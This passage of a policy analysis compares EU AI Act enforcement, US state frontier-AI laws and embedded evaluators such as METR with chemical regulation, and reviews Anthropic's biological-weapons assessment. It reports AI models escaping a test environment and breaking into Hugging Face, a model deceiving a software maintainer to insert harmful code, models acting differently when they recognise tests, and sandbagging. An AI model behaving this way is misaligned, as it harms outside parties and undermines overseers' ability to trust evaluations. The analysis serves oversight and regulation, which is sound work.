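| Wider changes | Anything that alters the risks more generally, such as a new training method or a model whose reasoning is harder to read |

A developer must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail, a requirement with no close equivalent in a REACH dossier. For example, if the developer writes that a model is acceptable because novices can't get past a certain laboratory step with the model's help, anyone who later shows that novices can has refuted the report by the developer's own criterion.

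The evidence must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This is an improvement on what ECHA normally sees, which is only a company's summary of a study, but five samples are very few. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 5 percent of its attempts, five random samples will contain none about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). With 100 samples, the chance of seeing none falls below 1 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any important test.

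The Code also sets standards for the tests. The developer's testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most tests.

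The Code does not list required tests. REACH's annexes name the studies a company needs at each tonnage, so a German screener could find a gap in less than an hour. The Code gives question sets, simulated attacks and trials with human participants as examples, and lets developers choose any methods that are "appropriate" and at least "state of the art". Two developers could test for help with biological weapons in quite different ways and both satisfy the Code. An official who thinks one test is too easy has to argue this without a required test to cite.

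There are good reasons not to prescribe fixed tests. A fixed test can become useless within months as models improve, and developers might train their models to pass it. But without fixed tests, the AI Office has to employ people who could have designed the tests themselves, because people who can only follow a checklist won't find many problems.

### When the report is due and who can read it

Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time they put the model on the market. The copy must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve the report before release.

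A developer may also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. People can therefore be using an AI model for up to three weeks before its developer finishes the report, whereas a chemical company has to wait up to three weeks for ECHA's completeness check before it can sell a new substance.

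The rules on updates are stricter than those for chemicals. A developer must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that weakens that case, it must redo the assessment and the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. Companies update their REACH registrations every seven or eight years on average.

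The public sees at most a summary of the report. The developer publishes it only "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and leaves out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. An outside researcher can criticise the summary but can't check whether it gives a fair account of the full report.

### External evaluators

Signatories must normally have external evaluators test the model as well. The evaluators must be experts in the risk in question, and they may not depend on the developer financially or in any other way. They get the same sort of access, information and time as the developer's own testers. The Model Report must explain why the developer chose them.

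The Code allows two exceptions. One is for models that the developer considers "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The other is for cases where the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer may then rely on its own tests alone, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

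Christoph says few evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so this second exception could matter. How much it matters depends largely on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on that subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. A developer that chose a lenient evaluator before release therefore runs some risk that a stricter one will contradict its report afterwards.

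### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers release many models that are smaller or cheaper versions of others, and testing each from scratch would waste the time of the few people who can do it. The Code therefore lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment, much as a chemical company can use read-across.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed model P and now wants to release model Q, a cheaper one. P first has to qualify as a "safe reference model". It does so if it went through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve instead, without having gone through that process. In either case the developer must know the reference model well, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. (A developer can use another company's model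 only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights.)

Q then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for Q to cause the harm in question.
2. Q scores no higher than P, within a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
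3. The developer knows of no difference in Q's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The exemption works risk by risk, so Q might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. For the risks where Q qualifies, the developer doesn't need an external evaluator before or after release. If Q qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The developer still has to send the report to the AI Office, and the report must explain how both models meet the conditions.

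This is better designed than the read-across for solvent S, because the developer has to run benchmarks on Q itself. The most capable new models shouldn't qualify, because they will usually score higher than their predecessors.

The second condition is the weak point. A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right. If P and Q both score 98 percent on an old biology test, Q could still be far better at the laboratory problems the test leaves out. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should help, but the developer picks the benchmarks and decides which increases are minor.

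P can also lose its status as a reference model, for instance if somebody finds a way around its safeguards. The developer then has six months to find another one for Q or complete the parts of Q's assessment that it skipped. If several models use P as their reference, a mistake about P affects all of them.

### From information requests to recalls

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

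Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, Model Reports and other material. Unlike ECHA, it can also run its own tests. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the information isn't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

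The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set out the practical arrangements for these evaluations, including how it selects and involves the experts. A simple majority of the Scientific Panel, which has up to 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a systemic risk. A third of the members can also propose that the office request information from a developer, though the office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

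Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own servers mostly means switching it off, but a recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

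Under Article 101, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a formal request, gives misleading information or refuses access to its model.

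ECHA's decisions are weaker because it relies on national authorities to enforce them. On paper, the AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the European Commission, which can itself fine a developer and order it to recall a model.

The AI Office also has ways to learn what a developer has left out of its Model Report. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee can therefore tell the office about unfavourable test results that the developer did not report.

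### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026, two weeks before the powers took effect, showed why they might be needed. The company was running an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had loosened the models' safety constraints for the test, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used exposed credentials for four accounts at four outside services. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the break-in on 21 July. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests.

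*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office as well as publishing an account of it. According to TechTimes, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The complaint that the EU had to learn of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog therefore seems to be wrong.

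The complaint fits a later case better. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident called "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

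The Code sets deadlines but doesn't remove that doubt, because the developer still has to decide first that the incident was serious. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

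Whether the Act covers such accidents is also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued this puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

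Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but this helps only if the developer has signed and keeps its commitment. The Model Report doesn't help with an accident before release, because the developer doesn't have to file it until the model goes on the market. REACH also leaves small quantities unregistered, but a kilogram of a new solvent is unlikely to do harm outside the laboratory, whereas an unreleased model could break into another company's computers.

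### The first requests for information

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could only talk with developers about how they were complying. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus had by then postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change this date or the Office's enforcement powers.

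On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, declined to name the companies. The public therefore knows that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but not how many received questions about safety and security.

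Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in the second group, the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

These questions are sensible but mostly about procedure. A developer could answer all of them well and still have misjudged whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. So far the office has done the equivalent of ECHA asking how a laboratory is run, and it has not yet shown that it will challenge a developer's results.

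A company that doesn't answer a first request won't be fined immediately. Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

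On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given it documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests.

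The Commission sent the two companies more questions in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions come closer to a compliance check than the August requests do, because officials can compare a developer's assessment with an incident. The Scientific Panel met again on 23 November.

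The Commission has not announced an evaluation with access to a model, an order to change or withdraw one, or a fine for breaking these rules. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't take any of these steps. ECHA can take 12 months just to draft a decision, and none of the Commission's early cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year.

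### Self-declarations and dialogue

In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, joined them. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about the computation used and evaluation results. They also call on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and the removal of models from the market.

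The description is mostly accurate. A developer reports its own training computation, sets its own tiers, chooses the tests and usually the evaluators, and decides whether a model is similar enough to an older one to skip part of the process. The external evaluators and random samples do provide a check on the test results, so the letter's point is stronger for computation than for testing. A developer that undercounts its computation and stays below 10²⁵ operations may never file a Model Report for anyone to check.

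The Commission argues for starting with dialogue partly because it already gets answers that way. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. Officials still learning how these companies test their models may also get more from a conversation than from a formal reply that lawyers have checked. The Act provides for a structured dialogue before the office demands access to a model or orders measures. Christoph thinks binding commitments could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that if the talks end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

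The record so far suggests that dialogue works only when the Commission is ready to go further. Some of the companies that received the copyright questions had not answered informal ones, and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were not good enough. The office then made formal requests in both cases, within about three months of the incidents in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic. It should take the next step as readily if the answers are poor. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by early October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

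The unit that uses the new powers had 36 people at the end of July, according to The Next Web. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies, though they may not all join that unit. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit alone, along with much higher pay and faster hiring, because the same few experts can work for the developers or Britain's AI Security Institute. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

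Thirty-six people may be enough to read the Model Reports. If 15 developers each sent four reports or updates a year, the office would receive 60. At ECHA's rate of two or three checks a year per full-time evaluator, 36 people could examine about 70 to 110. But a Model Report may take longer to judge than a chemical dossier, since no annex lists the tests it should contain. The same people also have to investigate incidents, and repeating a developer's tests on the model would take far more time than reading about them.

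## US state laws and evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office can demand a developer's full safety report and test the model itself, but it has few people to do either. Three US states require less. They make developers publish their safety plans and can fine those that don't follow them. Some developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, where the evaluators can see evidence that regulators and the public rarely get.

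### California

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it.

The framework describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds but has to explain how it sets them.

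A developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. This makes formerly voluntary promises binding, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises three laboratory trials and runs two is in breach, but it could satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing" in many ways. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

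When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These internal-use summaries partly fill a gap in the EU system, where the Model Report isn't due until a model goes on the market.

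California's law requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the summaries. For those, the office only has to set up a confidential way to receive them and limit who can read them. A developer could send two paragraphs reporting that its tests found nothing worrying, and no official would have to ask for the tests. ECHA at least checks that a new dossier has all its required parts.

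Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

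Early in 2026, OpenAI faced a complaint that it had not followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can take such a case to court, so a critic who spots a breach can only report it. The Attorney General must then use the developer's own text to show what the framework required. The law makes an exception for misleading statements about compliance that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but not for breaking the framework itself.

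### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the Act requires as identical to California's. The two states differ in enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance, at the large developers' expense. Unlike California's office, the department also has a general power to write rules implementing the law, so it might be able to specify what a proper risk assessment contains.

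New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the office every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of AI models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

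The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and reporting, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

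An auditor could find that a developer ran every test in its framework even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything. A good auditor might still recommend harder tests, but the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is dangerous. The state is in a weaker position than the auditor because the developer may redact the report even when officials ask for it, whereas the AI Office normally gets an unredacted Model Report.

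| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who must judge the risk assessment | Nobody | Nobody explicitly, but the office monitors compliance | An auditor judges whether the developer followed its framework |
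| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill summary on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives $1 million as New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million, but a maximum is more plausible because it matches Illinois.

These fines are small for the companies involved. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.03 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would cost $300 million. A public finding that the company broke its own safety framework might hurt it more than the $3 million fine, but that requires someone to discover the breach.

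Employees may be the first to notice a problem, and California and Illinois protect those responsible for safety who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

The federal government could override state AI laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

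### Evaluators with company laptops

Before the Illinois deadline, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions.

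Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

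Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

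OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to agree to a delay. METR is on both companies' lists, so a mistake in its methods could affect the checks on two of the leading developers.

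METR's first major assessment under this kind of access took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, roughly as much as ECHA can spend on a compliance check. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and the use of AI. The assessment covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Checking the evidence on biological weapons or cyberattacks as closely would take more people.

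### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low. METR reviewed several of them before it moved into the offices.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field, relying partly on an internal survey about use of Opus 4.6. In its next review, in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

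The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the basis of the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The report would have failed a check like ECHA's, which covers whether the file contains adequate evidence, but would have satisfied a regulator interested only in whether the model was dangerous. The German reviews of chemical dossiers also left open whether conclusions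 that lacked adequate evidence in the file were nonetheless correct.

Besides the public report, METR used new non-public material from Anthropic and what it had already seen for the sabotage review. The earlier material included five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published its original criticism of the February report together with a second review that took account of planned corrections, and expected Anthropic to amend the public report. A registrant that ECHA criticises often gets years to make corrections, but it may have to run a new animal study, while Anthropic only had to correct a text.

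METR reviewed the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less confident in the version that METR read. The company's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would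 have been more informative.

The public sentence was accurate but left out most of the doubt. A reader with only the public version couldn't have noticed the omission, and the same could happen with the summaries that developers file in California.

METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR calculated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The same method gave 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

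### What the public still can't check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

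The heavy redaction is hard to reconcile with the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. The work began in August, before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may have applied. If later reports are as heavily redacted, the categories are not narrow in practice.

The redactions matter more because METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations. A second expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but only people with access to the data can reassess it.

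Other reviews lost less information to redaction. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may redact less about their agents' behaviour because it is a less valuable secret than the speed of their research.

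Reviewers also depend on the company for facts they can't establish themselves. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its assessment relied on, but METR could not publish the answers. A checklist like this is weaker than an audit in which the reviewer tests the assumptions, though a company that gave a false answer in writing will find it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

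### How independent is a guest?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In Illinois, by contrast, companies will pay their own auditors. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to give a favourable one, but a developer dissatisfied with one auditor can still hire a more lenient one the following year.

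Refusing money doesn't remove every pressure either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that ordinary accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given.

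The objection about authority is the most convincing. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. METR can publish a finding that a model is too dangerous, but the company can still release it. The charge of bias is weaker, because METR openly criticised the February report and found Anthropic's public wording in August less informative than it should have been. Still, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low. Nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if METR advised against a release worth billions of dollars.

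The Commission's March 2026 draft rules for experts who evaluate AI models covered only the previous 12 months and mostly formal ties, according to Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The EU has stricter rules for experts in other fields. Its medicines agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its food safety authority makes experts declare their interests over the past five.

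Uuk proposes letting experts move straight from developers into evaluator roles until August 2028, with stricter limits afterwards. He wouldn't copy the medicines rule at once, because few people outside the companies know how to evaluate these models. He would also bar evaluators from taking a job with any developer for 12 months after their appointment ends. This seems a good compromise for now, because a former employee may be the only person who knows where to look for problems, and an evaluator hoping for a job at the company has a reason to be less thorough.

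### Running the model

METR based most of its criticisms on evidence the developer had collected. An evaluator that runs the model can also collect evidence the developer didn't think to look for, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in July 2026.

The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

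The institute then replayed the scenario with changes. The model attacked no less often when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, its answer was often that attacking would be harmful. A safety report based on such questions could have recorded every answer accurately and still misled readers about how the model would act.

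AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with chemicals. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often stated that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they became safer or behaved well because they noticed the test.

Evaluators need deep access to detect whether a model is hiding its capabilities. In 2025 METR warned that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. The Commission's draft rules address this by including access to model weights and the same levels of access that a developer's employees have. They also let the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's tests, so that the developer can't adapt the model to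 them.

The British test was itself an accident, because it reached a real project whose maintainer had not agreed to take part. A regulator that runs dangerous models needs the same containment it would demand of a developer. Repeating this test safely requires a convincing imitation of the internet, whereas a chemical company's study of a solvent can be repeated in a laboratory with rats.

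## One biological-weapons assessment read as a dossier

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety. One chapter covers whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, much as one part of a REACH dossier covers whether a substance harms unborn children. An ECHA reviewer reading this chapter would want to know what the company claims, which tests support the claim, and whether anyone else could check those tests.

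Anthropic made two such judgements in autumn 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treated the model as able to help people make known weapons. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November, fell short of a higher threshold for new weapons.

### A precaution and a denial

Anthropic calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons. A well-funded team with such a model would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

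Anthropic has not shown that Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. Anthropic therefore assumes that its strongest models do, and adds safeguards. If the assumption is wrong, some biologists have been refused answers unnecessarily. A chemical supplier with a borderline test result can likewise choose the stricter category.

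A mistake about CB-2 would be more serious, because Anthropic could release a dangerous model with too little protection. The evidence has to be good enough to rule the ability out, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on that evidence.

Anthropic has reduced the harm such a mistake could do by adding safeguards before a model reaches CB-2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company releases its strongest model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as the two previous versions of Fable.

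*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic is making decisions in a grey area below its own threshold, and proposes written warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. These would be an improvement, because an outsider can see that Anthropic added safeguards but not what would have led it to leave them off.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The reasoning about Opus 5.5 can therefore be no stronger than the reasoning about Mythos 5.1.

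| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Experts work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median 2; two chemists about 3, one 0 | No number |
| Biologists paired with AI specialists plan a crop's defence against an engineered disease | Specialists' teams scored slightly higher than generalists' | No number |
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
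| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 |

The last three tests concern known weapons. The model scored above the threshold on both planning tasks and more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology questions. These results make the CB-1 assumption look reasonable.

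For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts, who scored the model from 0 (no more help than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). None of them gave it a 4. Anthropic also used two automated tests of biological modelling and design, built with Dyno Therapeutics.

Three chemists are a very small sample, particularly when two consider the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third finds it useless. They may disagree because of differences between the chemists themselves, their scenarios or their skill at asking questions.

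The crop exercise fits poorly with Anthropic's conclusion. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran it with five PhD-level biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the firm that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. That sounds close to the ability CB-2 describes, although a specialist in plant disease isn't necessarily one of the world's leading experts.

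Anthropic's case that the model falls short therefore depends heavily on weaknesses people noticed while using it. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. Its answers were too optimistic about practical obstacles until someone challenged them, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew the field caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward.

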